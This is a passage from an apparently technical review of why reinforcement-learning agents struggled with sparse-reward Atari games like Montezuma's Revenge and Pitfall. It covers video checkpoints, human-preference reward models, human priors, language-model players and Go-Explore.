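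They first had to make video frames comparable with emulator frames. They trained a network on three videos of each game to predict how far apart two frames of the same video were, with six possible answers ranging from "the same frame" to "21 to 200 frames apart". The colours and overlaid text stay much the same throughout a video, so the network had to rely on what changes as the game goes on, such as Joe's position or the things he is carrying. They also trained it to match frames with sounds, because the games play a particular sound when the player picks something up. The emulator produced no sound for the agent, but training on the soundtracks made the network more sensitive to keys and other important objects.

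The trained network turns each frame into a list of numbers $\phi$. Aytar and colleagues ran one further video through it and saved every sixteenth frame as a checkpoint. The agent then earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } \phi(\text{agent's screen}) \cdot \phi(\text{checkpoint}) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The lists are scaled so that the product of two identical lists is 1. Only the next two checkpoints count at any time, so the agent has to follow the video roughly in order and can't collect the same checkpoint twice.

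The reward for reaching checkpoints in the video is frequent. Aytar and colleagues count ten minutes of video as 9,000 frames, which makes about one checkpoint per second. A flawless player of Pitfall finds a treasure once every 560 decisions on average, but an agent that keeps up with the video earns a reward about every 16 decisions. If the agent trains on the checkpoints alone, it also loses nothing when it hits a log, so standing still no longer earns more reward than running.

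| Agent | What people supplied | Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | object detector | reaching objects; score | about 400 | not reported |
| Kaplan and colleagues | instructions, labelled frames | instructions and score | 3,500 | not reported |
| Hester and colleagues | recorded games | score | 4,660 | 57 |
| Pohlen and colleagues | five recorded games | score | first level completed | 3,997 |
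| Aytar and colleagues | four videos | checkpoints only | 37,233 | 54,912 |
| Aytar and colleagues | four videos | checkpoints and score | 58,175 | 76,813 |
| Human tester | | | 4,743 | 6,464 |

The agents in the table trained for different lengths of time and under different conditions, but the gap between the agent that learned from videos and the others is too large for that to matter much. Two years before Never Give Up, that agent scored about twelve times as high as the human tester on Pitfall. The same learning program without checkpoints never earned a point in either game. It also made no progress when the checkpoints were based on comparing raw pictures, so the trained network was essential.

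The fifth row is the most relevant to the dispute. The agent in that row never received the score during training and still beat the human tester many times over, because the player in the video was collecting points and the agent went to the same places. Adding the score still raised the result by 56 per cent in Montezuma's Revenge and by 40 per cent in Pitfall.

"Above human level" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The players in the four Pitfall videos scored between 27,334 and 114,000 points, and even the worst scored four times as much as the tester, so the agent was following experts. Aytar and colleagues also report the best policy for each game, and they tested it with no-op starts, which do little to prevent memorising. But the agent's success probably didn't depend on one lucky choice of video. When they took the Montezuma's Revenge checkpoints from two other videos, the agent cleared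 the first level both times, though with lower scores.

This paper and the one by Pohlen and colleagues both came out in May 2018, and both claim the first completion of that level.

### Rewards learned from human judgement

All these methods need somebody who can play the game, or at least describe how to play it. People can often recognise a good attempt at something they couldn't do themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues built on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each step a reward such that the preferred clip tends to have the higher total. If the totals for clips A and B are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the model predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

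$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}.$$

If the model's rewards total 2 for one option and 1 for the other, for instance, it predicts a 73 per cent probability that the person will choose the first. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the person's choices, and the agent learns from these rewards instead of a score. The person sees only a small sample of what the agent does, so the model has to generalise to the rest.

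Leike, Krueger and colleagues made the broader case in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), arguing that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. They also separate learning what people want, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which is left to reinforcement learning. Most tasks outside games have no score, and a designer who writes one by hand may leave out something important. A person watching the agent can object to behaviour nobody had thought to forbid.

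In Montezuma's Revenge, a reward of this kind could guide the agent before it reaches the first key, while the score is still 0. Most people would prefer a clip in which Joe reaches the rope to one in which he walks off a ledge, although both earn 0 points. Their judgements could thus serve as subgoals without anyone having to write an object detector. But people can only compare what the agent has done. If Joe never gets near the rope, no clip shows it, and a reward model trained on those clips would not necessarily assign it a high value. People can identify small steps in the right direction, but the agent still has to find each one by chance. One way round this is to show the agent some good play as well, which *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) does by combining human judgements with the demonstration method of Hester and colleagues.

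### Who solved the game?

Whoever wrote the 21 instructions for the first room had to know the way through it. The instructions list the ladders, the rope and the key in the right order, and finding that order by trial and error is most of what makes the room hard. The agent only has to work out which way to push the joystick between one instruction and the next. The same objection applies to the other methods. An object detector picks out the parts of the picture that matter, and a video shows the whole route. If Montezuma's Revenge is a test of exploration, these methods give the agent some of the answers. The help is also specific to one game, so the designer has to start again for the next one.

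Kaplan and colleagues concede that their comparison with other agents is unequal, but say this was deliberate. People don't learn alone either, they argue, and an agent in the real world could reasonably expect to get instructions in plain language. Their sentence-matching networks also worked in a room missing from their training data, so the method does more than memorise a route.

Designers also vary a lot in how much of the game they solve for the agent. A YouTube video contains no button presses, so Aytar and colleagues' agent had to discover how to climb, when to jump and how to survive a skull that wasn't where it had been in the video. They note that it learned its own timing for jumping over enemies while keeping to the expert's route. Nobody made the videos for the agent, so using them took little extra human work.

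A researcher who wants to know whether an agent can explore should withhold the route, because otherwise the score doesn't test exploration, but someone who just wants an agent that plays well has no reason to withhold it. The researchers who developed these methods mostly don't claim that the score is the wrong goal. Kulkarni and colleagues blame the failures on insufficient exploration, much as the supporters of bonuses do, and Aytar and colleagues describe their checkpoints as a way of guiding exploration. Their results show that people can supply what the agents were missing, but not that it had to come from people.

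Some later researchers have tried to get similar help without a designer. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps the two-level design of Kulkarni and colleagues but has the program find its own subgoals by searching the agent's recent experience for unusual events and for the centres of clusters of similar situations. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, this produced 11 subgoals, which the agent then learned to reach. This answers part of the objection, but only for the room where Kulkarni and colleagues had already shown that subgoals work.

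A language model can also take the designer's place. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in MiniGrid DoorKey, a small puzzle on a grid of eight by eight squares. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. It earns a reward only at the end, which is larger the fewer steps it took, and nothing for the key or the door. After each move, the program tells the language model LLaMA 3.2 what the agent's mission is and which objects it can see, and asks on a scale of 0 to 10 how far the new situation helps. The agent trains on

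$$r = r^{e} + \beta_1\, r^{\text{novelty}} + \beta_2\, r^{\text{LLM}},$$

where the middle term is an exploration bonus and the last is the language model's rating. To save time, the program stores each answer and uses it again when the same description comes up.

The results reported by Quadros and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the combination clearly beats either extra reward on its own. They ran the agent three times with the exploration bonus alone. One run averaged rewards above 0.6, one reached 0.2 to 0.4, and one learned nothing. Of the three runs that added the language model, two reached 0.3 to 0.5 and one stayed close to zero. The best of the six runs had no language model, and with so few runs the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

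The experiment does show that such a reward now takes little human work. The environment supplies the mission and the list of visible objects, so nobody had to mark places on a map, play the game or watch clips. The language model can rate a key as useful because its training text covers keys and doors. The agent itself lacks this knowledge, which a person already has before playing the game for the first time.

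## The view that the agents lacked knowledge people bring to the game

A third view is that the early agents failed because they lacked knowledge that people bring to the game. A person starting Montezuma's Revenge can guess that the key is worth having, that it opens the locked doors, that ladders are for climbing and that the skull is dangerous, so they have a plan before they score a point. The score is as sparse for a person as it was for DQN, and people search the room no more thoroughly than an agent does, but this knowledge lets them skip most of the pointless moves.

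Knowledge of this kind can change the odds enormously. Suppose that knowing what ladders and skulls are raises an agent's chance of passing each of the five obstacles before the key from one in ten to one half. The chance of getting the key in one attempt then rises from 1 in 100,000 to

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32}.$$

With five lives per game, that means a key every six or seven games, without an exploration bonus or any other extra reward. The figure of one half is a guess, but the argument doesn't require a player who is good at the game.

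On this view, written instructions and hand-picked subgoals worked because they gave the agent, one room at a time, a little of what a person already knows.

### Hiding what players recognise

If the view is right, people should play much worse when they can't recognise anything on the screen. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested this with a browser game they built to resemble the exploration problem in Montezuma's Revenge. It has platforms, ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. The player must take the key and then reach the door, and starts again after touching the enemy, landing on the spikes or falling off the bottom. The game shows no score and ends when the player succeeds, so people had even less reward to go on than DQN did.

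The researchers then redrew the game in several ways without changing how it works or the shortest route through it. In one more version, the ladders looked normal, but players had to press up and then alternate left and right to climb them. For each version, the researchers recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and nobody played twice. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible, but they didn't know what the goal was.

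| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Unusual ladders | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy and fire for the ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
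| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did. People had inferred from the pictures what the game would reward, and in what order. An agent trained on the score learns this only after it happens to do the right thing.

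It is less clear which side of the dispute the version with decoys supports. A plain block carries no meaning, but it stands out, and people go to look at it. When every stretch of platform had its own coloured block, they no longer knew where to look, and the average time rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. "Visit whatever stands out" is both knowledge and a method of exploration. Kulkarni and colleagues had given their agent much the same rule when they made every detected object a possible subgoal. Dubey and colleagues suggest steering agents' exploration towards things that stand out, and someone who blames poor exploration could accept that suggestion without changing their mind.

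The researchers conclude that general assumptions like this one matter more than knowing what a key or a ladder is, but that ranking depends on whether the added playing time is measured in minutes or as a multiple. Hiding the meaning of the objects added 2.5 minutes, and then hiding the objects among decoys added another 3.4, so the decoys did more harm in minutes. But the first change multiplied the time by 2.4 and the second by only 1.8. Disguising the platforms added 2.9 minutes, and then making each one look different added another 2.9, but the first change multiplied the time by 2.6 and the second by only 1.6. The experiment clearly shows that both kinds of knowledge help, but it is much less clear which helps more.

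### How much of the gap this explains

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, the researchers gave redrawn versions of a smaller game to a learning agent with an exploration bonus, since the full game was too hard for it. Disguising the objects, hiding them among decoys and disguising the platforms made no significant difference to the agent. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the average number of steps it needed. The researchers put this down to the agent's convolutional network, which treats similar-looking patches of a picture alike and so has that one assumption built in. These averages cover only the five runs per version that succeeded, so they wouldn't show whether the agent failed more often in some versions.

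The agent's speed counts against the strongest form of the view, that recognising objects is the whole difference between people and agents. In the smaller game, where a robot has to reach a princess, forty people finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. Another forty needed about 6,500 inputs after the researchers changed the textures to make objects much harder to recognise. The agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version, roughly 1,300 times as many as the first group and 600 times as many as the second. In the larger game, hiding all the visual clues slowed people by a factor of eleven. If recognising objects were the whole difference, people should have done far worse without it.

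Some of the remaining gap may come from knowledge that redrawing the pictures didn't remove. Players still knew that things fall down, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. Either turning the whole game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the average time to about 3 minutes. When Dubey and colleagues hid the visual clues, reversed gravity and scrambled the controls all at once, they found the game extremely hard to finish, though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

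The rest may have less to do with knowledge. Many players of the version without visual clues reported that they could finish it only by memorising it. They did so in about 20 minutes, far faster than DQN learns from a rare success. (The 20 minutes probably flatters people, though. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep others going.)

Prior knowledge can also hurt a player's score. Another small game had a princess in plain view and further rewards hidden in empty space. Thirty people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. This resembles a deceptive reward, except that the players' own assumptions mislead them.

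Human knowledge is also not necessary for a high score. Never Give Up and Agent57 beat the human tester in both Atari games without it, after years of simulated play. The view therefore better explains why people need so little practice than why DQN scored zero.

### A model that recognises the key

In 2018 nobody could easily give an agent this knowledge, except piece by piece. Models trained on huge collections of text and pictures now have a great deal of it, so researchers can test the view from the other side. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, let GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts both text and images, play the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had listed as hard to explore with sparse rewards. GPT-4o had no training on the task. For comparison, the researchers list scores for Rainbow at three stages of its training:

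| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 2.5 million steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 199 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 50 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 125 | 1,573 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 1,137 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
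| Venture | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1,513 | 1,188 |

GPT-4o correctly identified the goals in both platform games, such as retrieving the key and jumping over the pit, but failed to achieve them because it mistimed its moves. Sasso and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap". GPT-4o did best where success depended mostly on knowing what to do. In Freeway it recognised that the chicken should go up, and in Gravitar it saw an enemy in line with its ship, fired and immediately scored 250 points.

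The Pitfall score is worse than doing nothing and only somewhat better than the −229.4 for random play. A little knowledge of this game may lead to a lower score than none, because an agent that expects treasure ahead has a reason to run into the jungle, and running with poor timing loses points.

Besides its trouble with timing, GPT-4o failed to recognise the small pink square that represents the player in Venture. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an informal test of another OpenAI model, which operates a computer through its screen, also reports trouble with spatial relationships and contrasting colours.

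The test gave GPT-4o little chance to improve. Before each move it received four frames taken about 0.4 seconds apart, a list of the available actions, and a one-sentence question asking which action it would take to beat the game. A person with the same knowledge who misjudges the first jump over the skull can jump earlier or later on the next life. GPT-4o couldn't make that correction because it had no record of its earlier moves. Its score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge shows that recognising the key isn't enough to earn points, but it doesn't show what the same knowledge would achieve in an agent that learns from its mistakes.

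Sasso and colleagues also tested language models on a task where knowing about keys and ladders does not help. Four models had to find a reward on an empty five-by-five grid. When the prompt included the reward's position, they reached it in at least 95 per cent of games. When the position was hidden and changed every game, they succeeded in 27 to 86 per cent of games, depending on the model and the prompt. They often went back to squares they had already tried, even though the prompt listed their earlier moves. So a model with plenty of general knowledge may still explore badly when that knowledge does not help.

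Combining GPT-4o with an ordinary PPO agent worked better. The researchers trained the agent on Freeway and sometimes let GPT-4o choose the moves for a stretch. Over 100,000 steps, this agent learned faster than PPO alone or PPO with random network distillation. They chose Freeway because GPT-4o's plan for it was already right and easy to carry out, and they treat the gain as an upper limit on what this kind of help can do.

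### The same games in words

Describing a game in text makes it possible to test an agent without relying on its ability to interpret the screen. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for 23 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. A program read the console's memory and turned it into sentences about where the player and other objects were. Three small language models, with seven to eight billion adjustable weights each, chose the actions.

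The models scored below 10 per cent of the human level in more than 90 per cent of cases. Adding a summary of the game's manual or a sample of competent play more than doubled their scores on average. This fits the view that knowledge helps, but the scores were still low. Asking the models to reason step by step helped in some games but not in others.

Sasso and colleagues cite this work as evidence that language models plan much better when they don't have to interpret pictures. Its results hardly support that claim, but they don't rule it out, because the models were small and each test lasted only 1,000 steps, a little over three minutes at about five decisions a second. A full game of Pitfall lasts twenty minutes, so if the human scores come from full games, the short test explains part of the shortfall.

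### GPT-6 Astra plays Montezuma's Revenge

In September 2026 Joey Krug published a video that reportedly shows GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, playing Montezuma's Revenge through level 3, with the game paused while the model reasoned. One informal video can't establish a success rate, and getting through three levels doesn't require entering all 24 rooms, as the Metaculus question on weakly general AI does. Still, GPT-4o had scored zero in the first room, so the difference needs explaining.

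One possible explanation is general knowledge of keys and skulls, but GPT-4o had that too. Another is that Astra was trained on text about this particular game. Many papers describe the first room move by move because it is researchers' standard example. Players have also written guides. TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge - for C64* explains that each pyramid ends in a treasure room at the bottom and that an amulet makes enemies harmless for a while. That guide covers a home-computer version with more levels than the Atari cartridge, but much of it applies to both. A model that can draw on such pages doesn't have to work out where to go.

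But an agent that has read a walkthrough still has to time its jumps, and knowing a game well doesn't guarantee steady progress in it. Minecraft is one of the most thoroughly documented games. The evaluation company Vals AI ran the GPT-6 Astra model on it for 141 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. Astra got further than any other AI system in that test, then lost all its equipment in an explosion and spent hours doing little but farming. Its notes suggest that it had also mistaken sugar cane for a creeper, a monster that explodes.

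The remaining candidate is thinking time, and another informal run shows roughly how much of it a model can use. An enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play all of Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms, and paused the game whenever the model was thinking. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the full recordings last about 24 hours and the version without the pauses about two, so Astra spent roughly eleven hours thinking for every hour of play. Astra also received the character's position along with the screenshots, which Atari researchers would count as domain knowledge. CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark.

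A pause gives a model an advantage over a person, who has to react while the skull keeps rolling. It gives no advantage over the earlier agents, including DQN and GPT-4o, because the Atari emulator always waits for the program to choose its next action. The pause probably helps only if the model can use it to work out a series of moves and compare it with what happened last time.

### Games without a walkthrough

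Using unfamiliar games can prevent players from relying on remembered walkthroughs. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, created ARC-AGI-3 for this kind of comparison. Its abstract, turn-based games have no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers tried to make the games require only "core knowledge", a term from psychology for what people grasp very early in life, such as that an object moves as a connected whole. Knowledge learned later, such as what a key is for, should therefore give a player no advantage.

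When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models that the foundation tested scored 0.50 per cent, according to R&D World. Those models had been trained on an enormous amount of text about the world, so knowledge acquired from text was not enough to do well on the test.

Astra's scores in September 2026 were far higher, but they depend heavily on the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the foundation's semi-private games for six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks:

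| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9 per cent, which matches the best result with the second harness. The best comparable figure for ranking Astra against other companies' models is 62.7 per cent.

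With the Standard harness, more thinking mostly helped, though Astra did worse on the low thinking setting than with no thinking. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of thinking made almost no difference. Astra seems to have gained more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from thinking longer about each move. This is relevant to GPT-4o's failure because GPT-4o had to choose every joystick action without any record of the previous one.

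Astra also needed little experience. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median for people who finished the level. The exploration agents that mastered Pitfall had needed years of play. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote down the objects, their coordinates and the rules it had worked out, and planned its moves from these notes. This suggests that a model can explore an unfamiliar game efficiently without a walkthrough, which makes it more plausible that Astra relied on more than recall in Montezuma's Revenge.

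The comparison has limits, because turn-based games don't require players to time their jumps. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, accepts that the result is impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the robustness of this ability the key question and complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. Without that information, it is hard to tell how much Astra relied on general knowledge and how much on training with similar puzzles.

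The method of Dubey and colleagues could test this view more directly in Montezuma's Revenge. A researcher could rearrange the rooms but keep the familiar pictures of keys and ladders, so that walkthroughs would be useless but general knowledge would still help. Redrawing the objects as plain blocks would then make most of that knowledge useless too. Running each version with different limits on reasoning, and with and without notes from earlier lives, would show how much the thinking contributes. If Astra still got through the rearranged rooms but failed with plain blocks, that would be good evidence for the view that the agents failed because they lacked knowledge.

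## Can the score alone train a good player once points are within reach?

Researchers can test the reward separately from exploration by starting the agent close to the points, since the emulator can save and reload a game at any moment. An agent that starts right in front of the key can find it without an exploration bonus or any idea of what keys are for. If it learns to play well from such starts with only the score as reward, the score was an adequate reward and the difficulty lay in reaching the points. Otherwise, the problem is in the score or in how the agent learns from it.

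### Starting points from a human game

Hosu and Rebedea ran a test of this kind in 2016. They saved 100 moments from a person's play of Montezuma's Revenge and trained DQN on the score, starting each training game from a random one of these moments. They also stopped every game after 30 seconds, because an agent standing still in a safe spot would otherwise have filled its replay buffer with records it could learn nothing from.

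After 50 million frames, Hosu and Rebedea tested the agent from 100 other moments of human play. It averaged 379.1 points, against 177.1 for random play. DQN averaged only 47 points from human starts in DeepMind's tests, but random play also scored lower there, averaging 25, so Hosu and Rebedea's starting points were probably closer to rewards.

The agent had learned to collect whatever was nearby. In the first room, it climbed the left-hand ladder and took the key. It didn't learn to avoid monsters, and Hosu and Rebedea blame this mostly on the score, which doesn't fall when Joe dies. Even without a penalty, an agent that expects more points loses them by dying, but most of their saved moments had no reward within easy reach. The score can teach an agent to stay alive only if the agent has learned that there is more to collect.

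### Working backwards from the end

Salimans and Chen also started their agent from moments in a recorded game, but in a fixed order, from the end of the recording to the beginning:

1. The agent plays 1,024 copies of the game at once, all starting shortly before the end of the recording.
2. It learns by PPO, with only the score as its reward.
3. When at least 20 per cent of its games match or beat the points the person earned from there on, the starting point moves slightly earlier.
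4. This continues until the agent starts where an ordinary game does and no longer needs the recording.

The agent therefore learns the first room last, when it can already play what comes after it. The agent also has a memory of recent screens, which would be empty if a game began in the middle. The program fills this memory by replaying the few recorded moves just before each starting point, and leaves those moves out of the training data.

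The cliff walk, with two possible actions at each step and a reward only at the far end, shows how much this saves. Starting one step from the end, the agent has one decision to learn and needs two attempts on average. Starting two steps from the end, it again has only one new decision to learn, because it already knows the last one. If one success is enough to learn a decision, a walk of $N$ steps takes about $2N$ attempts instead of $2^N$. Successful attempts get longer as the start moves back, however. From $k$ steps away, the agent wastes one step on average before it gets the new decision right, and then needs $k$ steps to finish. The total number of steps is

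$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(k+1) = \frac{N(N+1)}{2} + N.$$

For a walk of 40 steps, that makes 80 attempts and 860 steps. Without the recording, the agent would need about a trillion attempts.

In a July 2018 blog post, Salimans and Chen describe the learning time as linear in $N$, while their later paper calls it quadratic. The descriptions may disagree because one counts attempts and the other counts steps. When they tested the cliff walk with a real learning program, its running time grew quadratically.

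The order of the starting points was essential. Salimans and Chen report that the recording didn't help unless they moved the start gradually backwards. Moving it on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent was ready, didn't give good results on Montezuma's Revenge either. This may partly explain why random starting points had helped DQN so little.

Salimans and Chen, who call themselves novices at the game, recorded their demonstration with a tool that let them rewind after a mistake. The demonstration lasts about 15 minutes and scores 71,500 points. The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes, partly by picking up diamonds they had left behind. It had no exploration bonus, no reward for copying the demonstration and no penalty for losing a life. It still learned to keep Joe alive, so an agent can learn to survive from the score alone when more points are within reach.

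### How much of this the agent had memorised

The agent scored its 74,500 points in a nearly deterministic game. With sticky actions, it averaged about 10,000. Burda and colleagues' PPO agent, also playing with sticky actions, scored about a quarter of that without a bonus and about the same with random network distillation in their larger experiment. So in a game with some randomness, a recording of the whole route helped about as much as a good exploration bonus. Burda and colleagues' agents had an advantage, though, because they trained with sticky actions and this one didn't.

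The method also required a lot of computation and was unreliable. Training took about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play, and ran on 128 graphics processors for two weeks. According to the notes that accompany the code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), some runs never succeeded, and the one that did needed a restart from a saved copy halfway through.

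The method failed on Pitfall and on Gravitar, another game with sparse rewards. Salimans and Chen offer two explanations. They found both games hard to play themselves from the shrunken pictures the agent receives, and larger networks helped the agent somewhat. They also couldn't find the right amount of randomness. An agent needs enough to keep learning, but too much prevents it from getting through a long game. At the usual rate, an agent makes about 10,800 decisions in twelve minutes. If one in a thousand were a fatal slip, Joe would die about eleven times, and he has only five lives.

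The failure leaves open whether Pitfall's score can train a good player, even with a person's route as a guide, though neither explanation implies that the score is the wrong reward.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore, developed at Uber AI Labs, uses a search program instead of a person to find a route through the game. An agent then learns from that route much as Salimans and Chen's agent learned from the human's.

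Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed Go-Explore around two weaknesses they see in agents with an exploration bonus, one of which they call detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one before random moves take it into the eastern one. By the time it has explored the eastern maze, the way back to the unexplored half of the western maze is familiar and earns little bonus. The network has probably forgotten the route as well, so the agent may never return to explore the rest.

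The other weakness, derailment, happens on the way back to a promising place. Most agents explore by making random moves throughout the game, including on stretches they already know. With a random action at each decision with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of completing $n$ decisions without one is

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If an agent moves at random with probability $\epsilon$, its chance of making 100 decisions in a row without a random move is 37 per cent when $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and about 1 in 38,000 when it is 0.1. A route of that length takes less than seven seconds to play. Many random moves do no harm, but a single one on the rope can kill Joe.

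Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive of every place it has reached. To group similar screens, the program first shrinks each one to a grey picture 11 pixels wide and 8 high, with only a few shades. Screens that look identical at this size count as one place, called a cell. For each cell, the archive holds a saved emulator state, the actions that led there and the score along the way. The search repeats four steps:

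1. Choose a cell from the archive, with some preference for those it has rarely visited.
2. Load the saved state, which puts Joe there at once.
3. Take 100 random actions, with a 95 per cent chance each time of repeating the previous one.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If a route to a known cell scores more than the old route, or scores the same in fewer steps, replace the old one.

Joe repeats each action for about 20 decisions, so he can cross a floor or climb a ladder instead of jittering in place. This phase uses no neural network and involves no learning.

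For Montezuma's Revenge, the probability of choosing a cell was proportional to

$$W = 1 + \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{chosen}} + 0.001}} + \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n_{\text{seen}} + 0.001}},$$

where $n_{\text{chosen}}$ is the number of times the search has started from the cell and $n_{\text{seen}}$ the number of times it has passed through. A cell that the program has just discovered has a weight of about 4.5. One that it has chosen 100 times and seen 10,000 times has a weight of about 1.01, so the new cell is more than four times as likely to be next. Pseudo-count bonuses use the same inverse square root. There, however, it is a reward that an agent has to learn from before it fades, whereas here it only decides where the search resumes.

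The search uses the game score only to choose between two routes to the same cell. This matters in Pitfall, where losing points early teaches other agents to stand still. If Harry loses points by hitting three logs on his way to a new screen, the search still adds that screen to the archive.

### From a route to a player

The search produces a list of actions that works only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way again. In a second phase, called robustification, Ecoffet and colleagues used the program's own routes as demonstrations to train a neural network with Salimans and Chen's backward method, adding no-op starts and sticky actions. Training with a single demonstration that finished the first level succeeded in only 40 per cent of attempts, while training with ten at once succeeded in all five attempts.

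The final player therefore learned from the score, without a bonus or a human demonstration. It also plays from the screen image alone, even in the versions where the search program had domain knowledge. In those versions, a cell consists of the character's position and the room number instead of a shrunken picture. In Montezuma's Revenge, it also includes the level and the keys Joe is holding.

Go-Explore's reputation rests on several quite different results. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, improved the method, and the work appeared in *Nature* the following year. These are the average scores of the trained players, all with sticky actions:

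| Version | Domain knowledge in the search | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | no | 43,763 | no reward found |
| 2019 | yes | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2020 | no | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2020 | yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Human tester | | 4,753 | 6,463 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the 2019 search without domain knowledge finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs and found 35 rooms on average, including some on later levels. The players trained on its routes finished the first level 99.8 per cent of the time. They scored about nine times as much as the human tester, and somewhat more than the 34,900 points that Ecoffet and colleagues cite for a human expert. These results are stronger evidence that the score can train a good player of this game than the 74,500 points from the recorded game, because the players coped with sticky actions and every training attempt with ten demonstrations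 succeeded.

With domain knowledge, the search finished the first level after 58 million frames on average, compared with 640 million without it (counting only the runs that finished). With that knowledge, it also completed nine levels and found 238 rooms.

In 2019, the search succeeded in Pitfall only when it had domain knowledge. Without it, the search found 22 of the 255 screens and no treasure. Many jungle screens look alike, so shrunken pictures of different places fell into the same cell, and the program mistook new screens for old ones. With room numbers, it found all 255 screens and routes worth about 70,000 points. The 2020 version adjusts the size and shading of its shrunken pictures during the search. Even without domain knowledge, this let it score slightly higher than the human tester.

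### What it took to learn Pitfall from the score

Even after finding Pitfall's treasures, Ecoffet and colleagues couldn't train a player in 2019 on routes lasting the full twenty minutes. They suspect the network couldn't distinguish similar screens that required different actions. The network had a memory, but the backward method starts the agent in the middle of a game, without the history it could use to work out where it is. Training succeeded only after they cut the routes to about half that length. The resulting players averaged more points than any of the demonstrations, so they had learned something that also worked in the rest of the jungle.

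They also had to change how the agent received the score. The backward method normally clips rewards, but they found that clipping made learning nearly impossible in Pitfall, so they multiplied all rewards by 0.001 instead. A treasure worth 4,000 points became a reward of 4, and a loss of 100 points became a reward of −0.1, so rewards kept the same proportions as in the game.

Another change was to the original program's time-saving rule, which ended an attempt if its score stayed behind the demonstration's for too long. This rule makes sense if the score can only rise, but in Pitfall one collision could put an agent behind and end an otherwise promising attempt. These two problems may explain part of Salimans and Chen's failure on the game, though they blamed the pictures and the amount of randomness.

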